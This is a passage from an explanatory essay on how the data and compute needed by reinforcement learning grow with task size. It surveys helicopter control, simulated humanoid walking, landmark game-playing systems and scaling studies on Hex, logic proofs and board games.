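- They wired the policy's small neural network by hand, using simple reasoning about which control should respond to which variables. The control that tilts the rotor forwards or backwards, for instance, depends only on the forward position error, the forward speed and the pitch.
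- The reward was dense. It penalised distance from the target, speed, heading errors and large control movements, and the team scaled these penalties to similar sizes. If the simulated helicopter reached a state with too little flight data nearby for a prediction, the program treated this as a crash and subtracted 50,000.

The competition manoeuvres took still more engineering. The helicopter always lagged behind a target point moving along a path, and the original reward would have penalised this lag even on a perfect flight. The team therefore rewarded staying close to the path and making progress along it. They also added connections to the policy network, and they delayed vertical movements because the helicopter climbs much faster than it moves sideways.

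Data-efficient methods still benefit from this kind of knowledge. *Learning control of underactuated double pendulum with Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies MC-PILCO, a descendant of PILCO, with a type of model designed for mechanical systems.

### Walking in simulation

Since then, robotics researchers have largely replaced the model fitted to a pilot's data with a physics engine, a general program that calculates how bodies move and collide. Few real robots would survive the practice needed to learn to walk, for example. According to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), learning a stable gait typically takes tens of millions of interactions, which would mean months of continuous operation on a real robot. At 50 decisions a second, 50 million interactions take about 12 days, so the paper's estimate of months seems to allow for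 slower robots or time lost to falls and repairs.

A graphics processor (GPU) can simulate thousands of robots at once. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) trained two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, to walk at a commanded speed. Training took 15 minutes on one RTX 4090, a gaming GPU, and the policies then worked on the real robots. Describing the G1's state takes more than 50 numbers, compared with 12 for the helicopter. These include an angle and a velocity for each of its joints, of which it has at least 23.

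Simulators are never exactly right, so Seo and colleagues varied the physics during training. The simulated robots differed in mass, friction, motor response and control delay, walked on uneven ground, and received a shove every few seconds. A policy that copes with all these variations is more likely to work on the real robot, but the variations also make the task harder to learn. In the version with the most frequent shoves, PPO, long the standard method for such work, struggled, while the team's faster methods succeeded. These methods store past interactions and learn from them repeatedly, whereas PPO discards them after use.

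People still supply knowledge, though less than they did for the helicopter. Rewards for humanoid walking have often had more than 20 terms, many of them prescribing details of posture and foot placement. Seo and colleagues used fewer than ten. Their reward still included a guide for how high to lift the feet and a penalty for crossing them, and a curriculum increased the penalties as the robot learned to stay up longer. They also used the robot's left-right symmetry and based the range of each action on the joint limits.

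A learned model can reduce the requirements further, even when a simulator is available. In *XMimic and XSoma*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) trained a simulated G1 to walk on rough ground, using 4,096 simulated robots in parallel. Their method learns a neural network model of the robot's movements from the simulator and, like PILCO, calculates directly how each change to the policy would affect the predicted reward. On an H100, a data-centre GPU, the model generates experience about 65 times faster than the simulator.

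The program reached its target in 2.5 minutes on one H100 and in 46 seconds on four. FastSAC, one of Seo and colleagues' methods, needed about nine and a half minutes on one H100 and eight times as many simulator steps. These times exclude start-up and compilation, which add 20 seconds to three minutes. Bohlinger and Peters have not yet tried the policy on a real robot, and the simulated ground varied in height by only a few centimetres.

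The method works partly because the model has so little to learn. The program calculates foot positions, the height of the ground under the feet, rewards and falls exactly, and the learned model predicts only the robot's own motion. Small choices about the data still mattered a great deal. When every simulated robot added random variation to its actions, the policy looked good at first, but after about 45 minutes of training the robot sank into a crouch and fell in up to 61% of test episodes. Letting half the robots act without the variation fixed this.

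### What replaced the data

The amount of real-world data needed did not grow exponentially with the state dimension across these tasks. Filling a table with ten bins per variable would have taken centuries of helicopter flight, but the team used eight minutes. The walking policy needs no practice on the real robot before its first steps.

Simulated data did grow, but slowly for each added variable. If a walking robot with 50 state variables typically needs 50 million interactions, that is 100 times Anderson's 500,000 for the pole, which has 46 fewer variables. If the growth was exponential, each added variable raised the number of interactions by about 10%, whereas in the table each variable multiplies it by ten. A power law with an exponent just under 2 fits the two points equally well. Better methods may have hidden a steeper rise, so neither curve measures how RL scales.

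Human effort is the hardest input to measure. Ng and colleagues report the flight time to the second but not the hours they spent on the model, the network and the reward. Simulation hasn't removed this work. Seo and colleagues describe a cycle in which engineers train a policy, try it on the robot, find something the simulator got wrong, correct the simulator and train again, often many times. Fast training matters to them mainly because it shortens this cycle.

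Some of that effort carries over from one task to the next. The helicopter's model was useful only for that helicopter, but a physics engine works for almost any robot, and Seo and colleagues used nearly the same rewards for both of their humanoids. A new task can therefore take less effort than an earlier one with fewer dimensions, provided that its physics is well understood and someone can write down what counts as success.

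This matters for the pessimists' first premise because it means that a large number of variables alone does not make RL impractical. The evidence is much weaker for tasks that nobody can simulate, where a learner might have to gather its millions of interactions in the real world. Games are at the other extreme because their rules are a perfect simulator.

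## What game-playing systems cost, and how those costs fell

A game program can practise in its simulator for as long as someone pays for the computers, and laboratories have greatly increased the amount of practice. A backgammon program of the 1990s learned from about 11 million moves, while the system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019 learned from roughly 16 trillion decisions. This increase looks at first like strong support for the pessimists' first premise.

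### Five landmark systems

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a small neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself. DQN, which DeepMind published in 2015, learned Atari video games from the images on the screen, training from scratch on each game. AlphaGo Zero learned Go starting from random play (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a war game in which each side builds an economy and an army on a map it can only partly see (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). OpenAI Five controls a team of five heroes in Dota 2 (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

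| System | Practice | Decisions | Non-stop play | Computation | Standard reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon, given only the raw board | 200,000 games | 11 million | 4 years | No total published | Strong intermediate player |
| DQN, each Atari game | 200 million frames | 50 million | 39 days | 9.5 days of running time | Near human level on the median game |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3-day run | 4.9 million games | 740 million | 560 years | No total published | Beat the 2016 AlphaGo 100–0 |
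| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | 29 million games | 4.4 billion | 3,300 years | No total published | Beat a stronger AlphaGo 89–11 |
| AlphaStar, each agent | 60 million games | 95 billion | 1,100 years | 32 TPUs for 44 days | Above 99.8% of ranked players |
| OpenAI Five | 180 days of training | 16 trillion | Tens of thousands of years | 770 petaflop/s-days | Beat the world champions |

A TPU is a Google chip for neural networks, and a petaflop/s-day is a day of work at 10¹⁵ calculations a second.

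Many of the figures for decisions and years are estimates. The board-game estimates are based on 55 moves and ten minutes for a game of backgammon, and 150 moves and an hour for a game of Go. AlphaStar's are calculated from its training speed, about 25,000 new decisions a second for each agent, and the average gap of 0.37 seconds between decisions. The conversion to years depends heavily on such assumptions. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) estimate that the 21 million games played by AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, would take a professional 11,500 years at five games a day. At an hour a game without a break, the same games would take 2,400 years.

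A much lower figure for AlphaStar, 200 years of play, describes an earlier version that trained for 14 days on 16 TPUs per agent, according to bit-tech. Vinyals and Silver, answering questions online, said that 200 years was the most any agent had played and amounted to about ten million games.

### Where the cost came from in Go and StarCraft

AlphaGo Zero used much of its computation to search for moves during practice games, running 1,600 simulations before each move. Each simulation followed a promising line of play to a position the search had not yet examined. The neural network then gave a probability to each possible next move and estimated who would win. The program usually played the move its search had visited most. Afterwards, the network trained to predict both the search's choice and the winner of the game, which made later searches stronger.

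The three-day run used 1,600 simulations a move, so it needed up to 1.2 trillion network evaluations. The simulations gave the network a better move to imitate in every position, in addition to the win or loss at the end of the game.

AlphaStar's training compute went largely to its opponents. In StarCraft II, strategy A may beat B and B may beat C while C beats A, as in rock, paper, scissors. A program that plays only against its latest self can cycle through such strategies without improving. Vinyals and colleagues therefore trained a league of twelve agents. Three were the main agents, one for each of the game's races. The other nine, called exploiters, were trained to find weaknesses in those three or in the whole league.

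DeepMind's StarCraft II system, AlphaStar, trained a league of twelve agents, each with the same amount of hardware. Nine of them were exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in other agents, so three-quarters of the hardware went to training opponents for the three main agents. In a smaller test, adding exploiters raised the main agents' Elo rating from 1,540 to 1,824. The Register (2019) calculated that renting the league's 384 TPUs for 44 days would have cost about $3.24 million at Google's prices.

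That total excludes the 971,000 recorded human matches from which the agents learned to imitate players before any RL. Imitation alone put the agents above 84% of ranked players. In the smaller tests, an agent trained without human data reached an Elo of only 149, compared with 418 for the game's own "very easy" computer opponent.

Vinyals and colleagues explain that an agent is very unlikely to discover some strategies by chance. Using aircraft well, for example, takes a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps, and an agent that already fights well on the ground does worse when it first tries aircraft. At ten minutes each, the recorded matches amount to about 18 years of play. They were a tiny fraction of the total practice, but without them the agents would have learned far less from the rest.

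### The cost of being first

OpenAI Five trained over ten months, while its engineers revised the program and the game's publisher updated the game. The engineers changed the network or its environment more than twenty times, each time transferring what the system had learned instead of starting again. After it had beaten the world champions, they trained a second system from scratch with the final design. The second system used 150 petaflop/s-days of compute, about a fifth of the first system's 770, and won over 98% of the games between them.

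The first figure therefore covers working out how to train a Dota 2 player as well as training one. Even the second includes extra computation used to finish training sooner. Berner and colleagues found that, early in training, processing about eight times as much data at once made learning 2.5 times faster. Reaching the same skill thus took about 3.2 times as much computation, although they suspected that the speedup would be larger later in training.

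OpenAI also changed the task to reduce the computation it required. The program read the game's data directly because drawing every frame as an image would have taken many times more computation. It supported only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and hand-written code controlled which items it bought. People describe the result simply as "Dota 2", though each of these choices affected how much computation it took.

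The other published totals have a similar problem. Dorner (2021) points out in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* that they usually cover only the final training run. Researchers often don't report the experiments they used to choose its settings.

### The same Atari games with less practice

Dorner used training curves from published papers to find how many frames each method needed to match DQN's median score across 57 Atari games. The lowest number of frames needed halved about every 11 months. For targets set by three later methods, it halved every 10, 15 and 18 months.

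These estimates describe progress up to 2020, and they rely on curves produced under slightly different conditions. Dorner also warns against extending such trends. On one simulated walking task, the trend implied that a program would soon learn from a single interaction, which is almost certainly impossible.

A later comparison gives a similar rate. Ye and colleagues introduced EfficientZero, which learns a model of the game and uses it to search, much as AlphaGo Zero uses the real rules. Earlier programs of this kind trained the model mainly on rewards and results, which give little information per step. EfficientZero also trains it to predict a summary of the next screen, consisting of at least a few hundred numbers, so it learns much more from each interaction.

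After 400,000 frames, or about two hours of play, EfficientZero's median score across 26 games was 109% of a human's. DQN's median was 96% after 200 million frames, 500 times as many. EfficientZero's mean score was somewhat lower than DQN's, at 194% to 220%. A 500-fold reduction in frames between February 2015 and November 2021 means the number halved about every nine months.

Other comparisons give smaller savings. Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues introduced BBF, a model-free program that also surpassed human level after about two hours of play, in *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023). They judged it by the average of the middle half of its scores, which reduces the influence of unusually easy and hard games. By that measure, BBF needed at least 16 times fewer interactions than DQN and similar methods.

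The original programs also used more training data than they needed. *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020) reports that a simple change let DQN-type programs match their usual results in games such as Pong with 5% to 10% of the data.

The 26 games exclude games that require advanced exploration or memory. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) covers all 57 games. Its agent, MEME, surpassed the human benchmark on every one within 390 million frames and needed, on average, 63 times fewer interactions per game than its predecessor. But 390 million frames is still about 75 days of play, nearly 1,000 times the two-hour budget. Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye, which are known for being hard to explore, were among the last games it mastered.

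More recent work has mostly kept the two-hour budget and tried to raise the score. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) reports better results than DreamerV3, a general-purpose model-based method, on budgets of 50,000 to 200,000 interactions across several kinds of task. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still named EfficientZero V2 as the best on the Atari benchmark. These results show better play from the same amount of practice, so they don't give a halving time to compare with Dorner's.

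The training needed to match an old result also fell in Go. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help*, the previous AlphaGo had played 30 million training games over several months. AlphaGo Zero surpassed it after 36 hours and had played 4.9 million games by the end of its third day. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days and 29 million games, which produced a much stronger player.

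### Savings in interactions and savings in computation

Much of the reduction in interactions on Atari came from training more on each one. DQN updated its network once every four interactions, while BBF made eight updates per interaction, a rate 32 times as high. Over a full run, DQN made 12.5 million updates from 50 million interactions, and BBF made 800,000 from 100,000. The number of interactions fell 500-fold, but the number of updates fell only about 16-fold, and each update trained a larger network. Even so, BBF trained in about six hours per game on one GPU.

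Using data more efficiently can take much more computation. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, trained five copies of BBF's network together and averaged their predictions. With the same 100,000 interactions, this raised the score from 0.84 to 0.96, where 1 is human level, but took about eight times as much computation. Both versions made fewer updates than BBF at its best. Making one network five times as wide took 14 times as much computation and lowered the score to 0.72, probably because the larger network fitted its limited data too closely.

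Reusing data also works better in some settings than in others. Berner and colleagues found that, early in training on Dota 2, using each piece of data two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and using it eight times could prevent the program from becoming competent. Their program, OpenAI Five, used PPO, which, unlike DQN and its descendants, is not designed to reuse old data. The reductions on Atari therefore may not carry over to games that call for a different method.

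### Whether the table shows exponential growth

The usual measures of complexity rank these games differently:

| Game | Choices per turn | Turns per game | Decisions in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | About 400, counting dice rolls | 55 | 11 million |
| Go | About 250 | 150 | 740 million |
| StarCraft II | 10²⁶ | Thousands | 95 billion per agent |
| Dota 2 | 8,000 to 80,000 | 20,000 | 16 trillion |

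Backgammon is more complex than Go when measured by choices per turn, but programs needed far less practice to learn it. Tesauro suggests several reasons why it was easy to learn, none of which is reflected in the number of choices. The dice lead the program into varied positions without deliberate exploration, and even random play eventually ends in a win or a loss. Small changes to a position usually make only small changes to the chance of winning. Simple rules, such as avoiding exposed pieces, are enough to beat a typical beginner. Tesauro expected such rules to help less in chess and Go, where the value of a piece depends more on the pieces around it.

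The amount of practice increased with the number of turns per game, but not exponentially. An exponential curve through backgammon and the three-day Go run rises by about 4.5% per extra turn and predicts about 10³⁹⁰ decisions for Dota 2. A power law through the same points predicts 6 × 10¹⁷. The actual number was about 1.6 × 10¹³, far below both.

This comparison rules out only one particular exponential curve. The programs used different methods. OpenAI Five received rewards for events such as collecting resources, so it did not have to learn everything from the final result. AlphaStar's main reward came at the end of the game, but its agents first learned from human games.

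Longer games do not always take more computation either. OpenAI estimated that AlphaGo Zero, which searched before every move, used about 1,800 petaflop/s-days. That is more than twice what OpenAI Five used two years later, without search, on a game with over 100 times as many turns.

The amount of practice also increased when the task stayed the same. Dorner found that the most ambitious Atari projects went from 200 million frames per game in 2015 to 90 billion within about five years, a 450-fold increase, or a doubling roughly every seven months. Over the same period, better algorithms reduced the number of frames needed to match DQN. Laboratories used the extra practice to reach higher scores and master the hardest games. Dorner attributes roughly half the rise in record scores to more practice, and the rest to better algorithms and more computation per frame.

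Faster computers made this increase in data practical. DQN took 9.5 days to process 200 million frames, while a 2019 program called MuZero processed 20 billion in 12 hours on tens of TPUs. Equipment and budgets help explain why record-setting systems used so much data, even when the games had not become harder.

Budgets also limit which games appear in the table. If training a champion at a game had required a million times more computation than OpenAI could afford, that game would not be there. The most expensive successes at any date tend to cost close to what leading laboratories can pay. Dorner cites an estimate that the computation used by the largest AI projects doubled every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2018. The highest training costs could therefore have risen exponentially over time even if the cost of RL grew only slowly with task complexity.

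This selection effect also weakens the optimists' case. The table contains only successes, so games whose costs grew exponentially may be missing because nobody could afford to finish the work. An experimenter can avoid this problem by enlarging one game in planned steps and recording the failures as well as the successes.

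## Experiments that vary the size of the task

Hex suits such an experiment because its rules work on a board of any size. Two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped grid of hexagonal cells, and each tries to join two opposite sides with an unbroken chain. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 to measure how the compute needed to learn Hex grows with board size.

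### Hex from 3×3 to 9×9

AlphaZero learns from self-play guided by search, as AlphaGo Zero does. For each board, Jones trained networks of several sizes and saved copies during training, which gave about 2,800 programs of different strengths. Games between these programs determined their Elo ratings. The programs also played MoHex, an existing program that plays perfectly on boards of this size, to show how far they were from perfect play.

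Jones then took the highest rating that any program had reached with a given amount of training computation. Comparing only the best programs matters because the right network size depends on the board. A network that suits 3×3 Hex may be too small for 9×9, and its failure there would be weak evidence about how much computation it takes to learn the larger game.

On every board, programs with very little computation played no better than at random. Past a certain point, ratings rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in computation, until they levelled off at perfect play. Each added row (with its matching column) required 4 times as much computation to start beating random play and 7 times as much to reach perfect play. The second factor is larger because there is more to learn between random and perfect play on a bigger board. At 500 points per tenfold increase, that gap grows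 by about 120 points per row.

Going from 3×3 to 9×9 adds six rows, so perfect play on the largest board takes 7⁶ = 117,649 times as much computation as on the smallest, or about 10⁵ times. Computation therefore grows exponentially with the width of the board, but much more slowly than the number of positions. Each cell is empty or holds a stone of one of two colours, so there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 ways to fill the small board and 3⁸¹ ≈ 4 × 10³⁸ ways to fill the large one. (This crude count includes positions that could never arise in a game.) The number of fillings grew by a factor of about 10³⁴ while the computation grew by about 10⁵. Over the whole range, computation grew roughly as the 0.15 power of the number of fillings, compared with a power of 1 for a program that had to learn about every position separately.

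The same results look different again when the measure is the number of cells:

| Measure of size | 3×3 | 9×9 | Growth in computation for perfect play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 3 | 9 | Exponential: 7 times per row |
| Cells | 9 | 81 | Slower than exponential: about 32% per added cell at first, 12% at the end |
| Possible fillings | 2 × 10⁴ | 4 × 10³⁸ | About the 0.15 power on average |

The percentages fall because each new row and column adds more cells than the last but multiplies the computation by the same factor of 7. The fourth row and column add seven cells, and the ninth add 17.

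### Exponential growth or a steep power law

Jones's study meets the first two conditions of the test for claims of exponential cost. It names both measures, training computation and board width, and it uses the same method throughout. The third condition, a wide enough range, is harder to meet. The width only triples between the smallest board and the largest, and a power law with an exponent of about 10.6 has the same end points, because 3^10.6 is also about 10⁵. This table compares the two curves, with the cost of the 3×3 board set to 1:

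| Width | Factor of 7 per row | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 343 | 1,600 |
| 9 | 118,000 | 118,000 |
| 11 | 5.8 million | 1.0 million |
| 13 | 280 million | 5.9 million |
| 19 | 3.3 × 10¹³ | 3.3 × 10⁸ |

The exponential and power-law curves also differ between the end points. Under the power law, the first added row would multiply the required compute by 21 and the last by only 3.5. Jones fitted a single formula to all the boards, in which every row has the same effect, so the constant factor of 7 is partly an assumption. But the formula fitted well, and results on small boards predicted results on larger ones, which would be surprising if the true factor fell that steeply. The evidence therefore favours exponential growth up to 9×9, although a gentler decline in the factor could easily go undetected.

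Training on larger boards would make the two curves easier to tell apart, because they differ by a factor of about 50 at 13×13 and about 100,000 at 19×19. But if each added row multiplies the computation by 7, even a 13×13 board would take 2,401 times as much computation as a 9×9 one. The experimenter would also need another measure of success, because nobody has a program that plays perfectly on boards that large.

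Some of this growth may come from the difficulty of Hex itself. Finding perfect moves on boards of any size is a PSPACE-complete problem, and there is no known polynomial-time method for solving such problems. A conventional program that doesn't learn would face the same difficulty. The factor of 7 also applies to perfect play, and a player that only needed to beat beginners could stop training much sooner.

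### Training more to search less

AlphaZero's strength depends on both its training and how much it searches during a game. Jones varied both and found that a program given 10 times more computation in training could keep the same strength with about 15 times less during play. This trade-off held until the program was searching only one position per move. It therefore makes sense to use more computation to train a program that will be run many times.

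At that rate, cutting the computation used in play by a factor of 100 takes about 50 times more training. Ord estimated that language models would need 10,000 times more RL training for the same reduction. The two figures measure different things, because the Hex programs learned everything through RL, whereas a language model's RL stage follows a much larger stage of text prediction. Still, the Hex result shows that RL doesn't always need such a large increase in training to reduce the computation used afterwards.

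### Proofs of increasing depth

In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did a similar experiment with a language model. The model reads a list of facts and rules, such as "if Alice is a cat, then Alice is a mammal", and has to say which of four statements follows from them. The size of the task is the *depth* of the proof, which is the number of inferences from the given facts to the conclusion. Each of the three wrong statements has the same kind of proof, except that one fact or rule is removed or reversed, so the model has to search for a proof of each statement to find the broken step.

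The researchers used outcome rewards to train a separate copy of a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for each depth, and counted the training steps each copy needed to answer 90% of new problems correctly. They did this for each of five systems of logic. The simplest has only "if-then" rules, and each of the others adds one more element: "and", "not", "or" and finally "for all".

In all five logics, the number of training steps grew as a power of the depth. The exponent was 1.05 in the simplest logic, so doubling the depth roughly doubled the number of steps. In the richest logic it was 2.60, so doubling the depth multiplied the number of steps by about six. An exponential curve fitted worse in every case, by a clear margin on a standard statistical criterion.

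The choice of training problems changed the exponent too. In the logic with "if-then" and "and", it was 1.33 with a curriculum that gradually increased the depth, 1.70 with a random mixture of depths, and 2.36 with only the deepest problems. At those rates, problems four times as deep need 6, 11 and 26 times as much training, respectively. The mixture worked much better here than in Motwani and colleagues' arithmetic chains, where it left the model worse than before training.

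This study also specifies its measures and keeps its method fixed, but the growth might be faster without two features of its design. First, the model chooses among four statements, so a random guess earns the reward a quarter of the time, however deep the proof. Success is therefore never rare, even at the start of training, which removes the main reason to expect exponential growth in training on long tasks. Second, the study counts training steps, and deeper problems probably need longer answers. If answer length grows in proportion to depth, the exponents for the total amount of text are higher by about 1, though the growth still follows a power law.

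Training did not teach the models to follow proofs of arbitrary depth. In the most expressive logic, the models trained on the deepest problems did no better than chance once problems were about three times as deep as any they had trained on.

The type of growth differed between Hex and the logic problems, possibly because the underlying problems differ in difficulty. An ordinary program can solve these logic problems in time proportional to the size of the proof, whereas no known program can find perfect Hex moves in polynomial time. Two tasks are too few to establish this explanation, especially as the Hex system started from random play and had to reach perfection, while the logic system started from a trained language model and had to reach 90%.

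### Lengthening the horizon

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, tested the effect of the horizon with a deliberately simple task. At each step, the program receives an image of a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset, classifies it, and immediately gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The next digit is random, regardless of the answer.

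The program's credit for an answer also included the rewards for later answers, discounted by γ as in Anderson's pole balancer. The researchers set

γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1)

where h is the horizon, and varied h from 1 to 256. At h = 1, γ is 0 and each answer gets credit only for its own reward. At h = 256, γ is about 0.992, and rewards hundreds of steps later still affect the credit.

Those later rewards contain no information about the answer, so counting them only adds noise. Because the digits are independent, their variances simply add up, and the variance of the noise is

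¼ × (h + 1/h − 2)

times the variance of a single reward. That comes to 31.5 for h = 128 and 63.5 for h = 256, so for long horizons, doubling h doubles the noise. Averaging over twice as many interactions cancels a doubling of the variance. The number of interactions should therefore follow a straight line, a + b × h, where a is the cost of learning to recognise digits and b × h is the cost of the noise.

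The results agreed with this prediction. For each size of network, the number of interactions needed to get 99% of the digits right lay close to a straight line, though the fit was worse for short horizons and large networks. The range of horizons, from 1 to 256 steps, is easily wide enough to exclude exponential growth. If each added step had raised the number of interactions by only 5%, going from 1 step to 256 would have multiplied it by about 250,000.

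The result covers only one of the difficulties of a long horizon. The digits stayed the same, and the experimenters changed only how far ahead the algorithm counted the consequences of each answer. A wrong answer never spoiled a later step, so the noise from separate steps added up. In a task where every step has to go right, the chances of success at each step multiply, and the number of attempts needed for a first success can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The program also did not need to explore, since a random guess is right one time in ten. Hilton and colleagues acknowledge these limits and note that most RL tasks do not have independent steps.

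### Measuring performance by its cost

The same study compared several games, so it needed a way to measure progress in each. In StarPilot, a simple shooting game, the program earns a point for each enemy it destroys. Reaching an average of 5 or 10 points takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but reaching 15 or 20 takes little more skill. A plot of score against computation is therefore uneven, more because of how the game awards points than because of how the program learns.

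Hilton and colleagues replaced the score with *intrinsic performance*, the least computation with which any network in a given family could reach that score. If the cheapest way to average 15 points takes a certain amount of computation, then every program that averages 15 points has that amount as its intrinsic performance, even if its own training took ten times as much. Writing I for intrinsic performance, N for the number of parameters in the network and E for the number of interactions, they found that

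I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^α + (E_c/E)^ε

where β, α, ε, N_c and E_c are positive constants that depend on the game. The two terms on the right represent the limits set by a small network and by too little practice. When practice is plentiful, the second term nearly vanishes and performance grows as a power of the network's size. With a very large network, it grows as a power of the number of interactions.

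A developer can use the formula to decide how to divide computation between a larger network and more practice. The formula can't show whether higher scores require exponentially more computation, because intrinsic performance is defined as equal to computation for the most efficient programs. Answering that question requires a separate measure of performance.

One of the games, CoinRun, has such a measure. An episode succeeds only if the program reaches a coin at the end of a level, so the number of failures per success is meaningful in itself. Hilton and colleagues' fitted curves imply that halving this number takes about 4.3 times as much computation in the game's easy mode and 5.6 times as much in its hard mode. The hard mode needs about 50 times as much computation as the easy one to reach one failure per ten successes.

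That is a large increase for one step in difficulty, but two levels can't show how the increase would continue. The label "hard" also doesn't measure how much harder the task is. The difficulty mode had no clear effect on the exponents in any of the three games the researchers tested in both modes. They suggest that people call a game easy when a nearly perfect score takes less computation, even if the last few points take much more.

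Differences between kinds of task were even larger. To make the best use of its computation, a network of a given size had to train about 2,000 times longer on a one-against-one version of Dota 2 than on digit recognition with h = 1. In earlier work by others, the corresponding gap between predicting small images and predicting text was only about 20-fold. Hilton and colleagues think longer delays between actions and rewards may explain much of the gap in RL. Their comparison doesn't test this, because Dota 2 differs from digit recognition in almost every other way.

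They also compared the programs with people:

| Game | Person | Program with an unlimited network (extrapolated) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot, slowed down for the person | A few episodes | 18 million interactions | About 10,000 |
| Dota 2, one against one | 50 to 500 hours (a crude estimate) | 5 billion interactions | 100 to 1,000 |

The ratio is smaller in the more difficult game. The StarPilot program had to learn to recognise objects from raw images, which people can already do, while the Dota 2 program received organised data about the game. The ratio therefore depends heavily on what each learner already knew, and it does not necessarily grow as tasks get harder.

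### Returns to computation on a fixed game

Other researchers have kept the task fixed and measured how much stronger a program gets with more computation. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained AlphaZero programs on Connect Four and Pentago. Players try to complete a line in both games, but a Pentago player also rotates a quarter of the board each turn and has up to 288 choices, compared with at most 7 in Connect Four. Pentago games were shorter, averaging about 17 moves compared with 25.

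"Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model" compares networks of many sizes trained to play Connect Four or Pentago, which has about 40 times as many choices per turn. Each run was repeated six times, and Elo ratings were calculated from games among 1,326 programs for Connect Four and 714 for Pentago. Playing strength, meaning the odds of beating a fixed opponent, grew as the 0.55 power of training computation in both games. It grew as the 0.88 power of the number of parameters in Connect Four and the 0.87 power in Pentago. The larger number of choices made almost no difference to how quickly strength improved.

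Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, did something similar for two single-player games, StarPilot and Craftax. In Craftax, a character gathers resources, fights and explores dungeons. To calculate Elo ratings without opponents, they had every program play the same 1,024 levels. The program with the higher score on a level counted as the winner, and a tie counted as half a win for each.

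This table puts the results on one scale. The last column gives the extra computation that a program needs to beat its earlier self by ten to one, which is a lead of 400 points:

| Game | Source | Elo points per tenfold computation | Extra computation for a 400-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | Jones | About 500 | 6 times |
| StarPilot | Zheng and colleagues | 241 | 46 times |
| Craftax | Zheng and colleagues | 224 | 61 times |
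| Connect Four | Neumann and Gros | About 220 | 66 times |
| Pentago | Neumann and Gros | About 220 | 66 times |
| Oware | Neumann and Gros | About 150 | 500 times |

The differences between the games do not follow any obvious measure of complexity. Oware, a game of moving and capturing seeds, gave the lowest return, although its players have at most six choices per turn. However, its games are long, at about 100 moves, and the largest networks failed to train properly. Neumann and Gros could not explain why Hex gave a much higher return than their own games. They suggest the cause may be the type of game or the network design, since Jones increased both the depth and width of the networks, while they changed only the width. The single-player figures may be close to those for Connect Four and Pentago only by coincidence, because comparing two scores is not the same as playing a match.

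These results don't show how much more computation a *larger* game would need. Two games can improve by the same amount with each tenfold increase in computation, even if one needs a million times more computation before it starts to improve. In Hex, ratings rose at about the same rate on every board, but larger boards needed more computation because the rise began at a higher level of computation and had further to go.

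### How far the curves predict

Zheng and colleagues tested whether small training runs could predict the results of larger ones. They fitted their curves to runs of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ calculations, then trained programs using 10 and 100 times as many calculations as the largest of those runs. With 10 times as many, the predicted win rates were wrong by about 6 percentage points in each game. With 100 times as many, the error was about 11 points, and both programs were weaker than predicted.

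The shortfall at 100 times was about 80 Elo points in each game. The programs performed as well as the fitted rates predict for a little less than half the computation they used. That is a small error for such a long extrapolation, but the gains may have been slowing. In Craftax, the last tenfold increase in computation added 98 points, whereas the curve predicts 224. The comparison slightly disadvantages the largest run, because the team tried only one network size for it but used the best of several for the smaller runs.

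The raw game scores were much harder to predict than the Elo ratings, especially in Craftax. The largest run reached 54.0% of the maximum Craftax score, while the previous published record was 20.6%. It used 135 billion frames, compared with 4 billion for the earlier program, because the team was trying to use computation efficiently rather than save data.

### Where the curves break

*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) found that in Oware and checkers, playing strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. At least in Oware, programs trained with different settings got stronger, so the networks had not reached the limit of perfect play.

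They trace the problem to how often each position comes up. In Connect Four and Pentago, players keep adding pieces, so games spread out into ever more varied positions and the most common ones are openings. In Oware and checkers, players remove pieces, and many games end in the same few nearly empty positions, which become some of the most common in the training data. The largest Oware networks predicted the results of endings better than smaller networks did, but did worse on openings, which they had learned early in training and later partly forgotten. The improvement on endings did not make up for this loss, because a short search can find the right move in most endings anyway.

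The explanation is incomplete, because removing the late positions from training does not fix the problem. In their 2022 paper, Neumann and Gros suspected that the cause was how their software represented the Oware board. In a simpler test problem with similar trouble, large networks trained well once a new version of the program had to beat the old one before replacing it, so a fault in the training method may be at least partly responsible. Someone who saw only the falling curve could easily have concluded that Oware was too complex for larger networks to learn any better.

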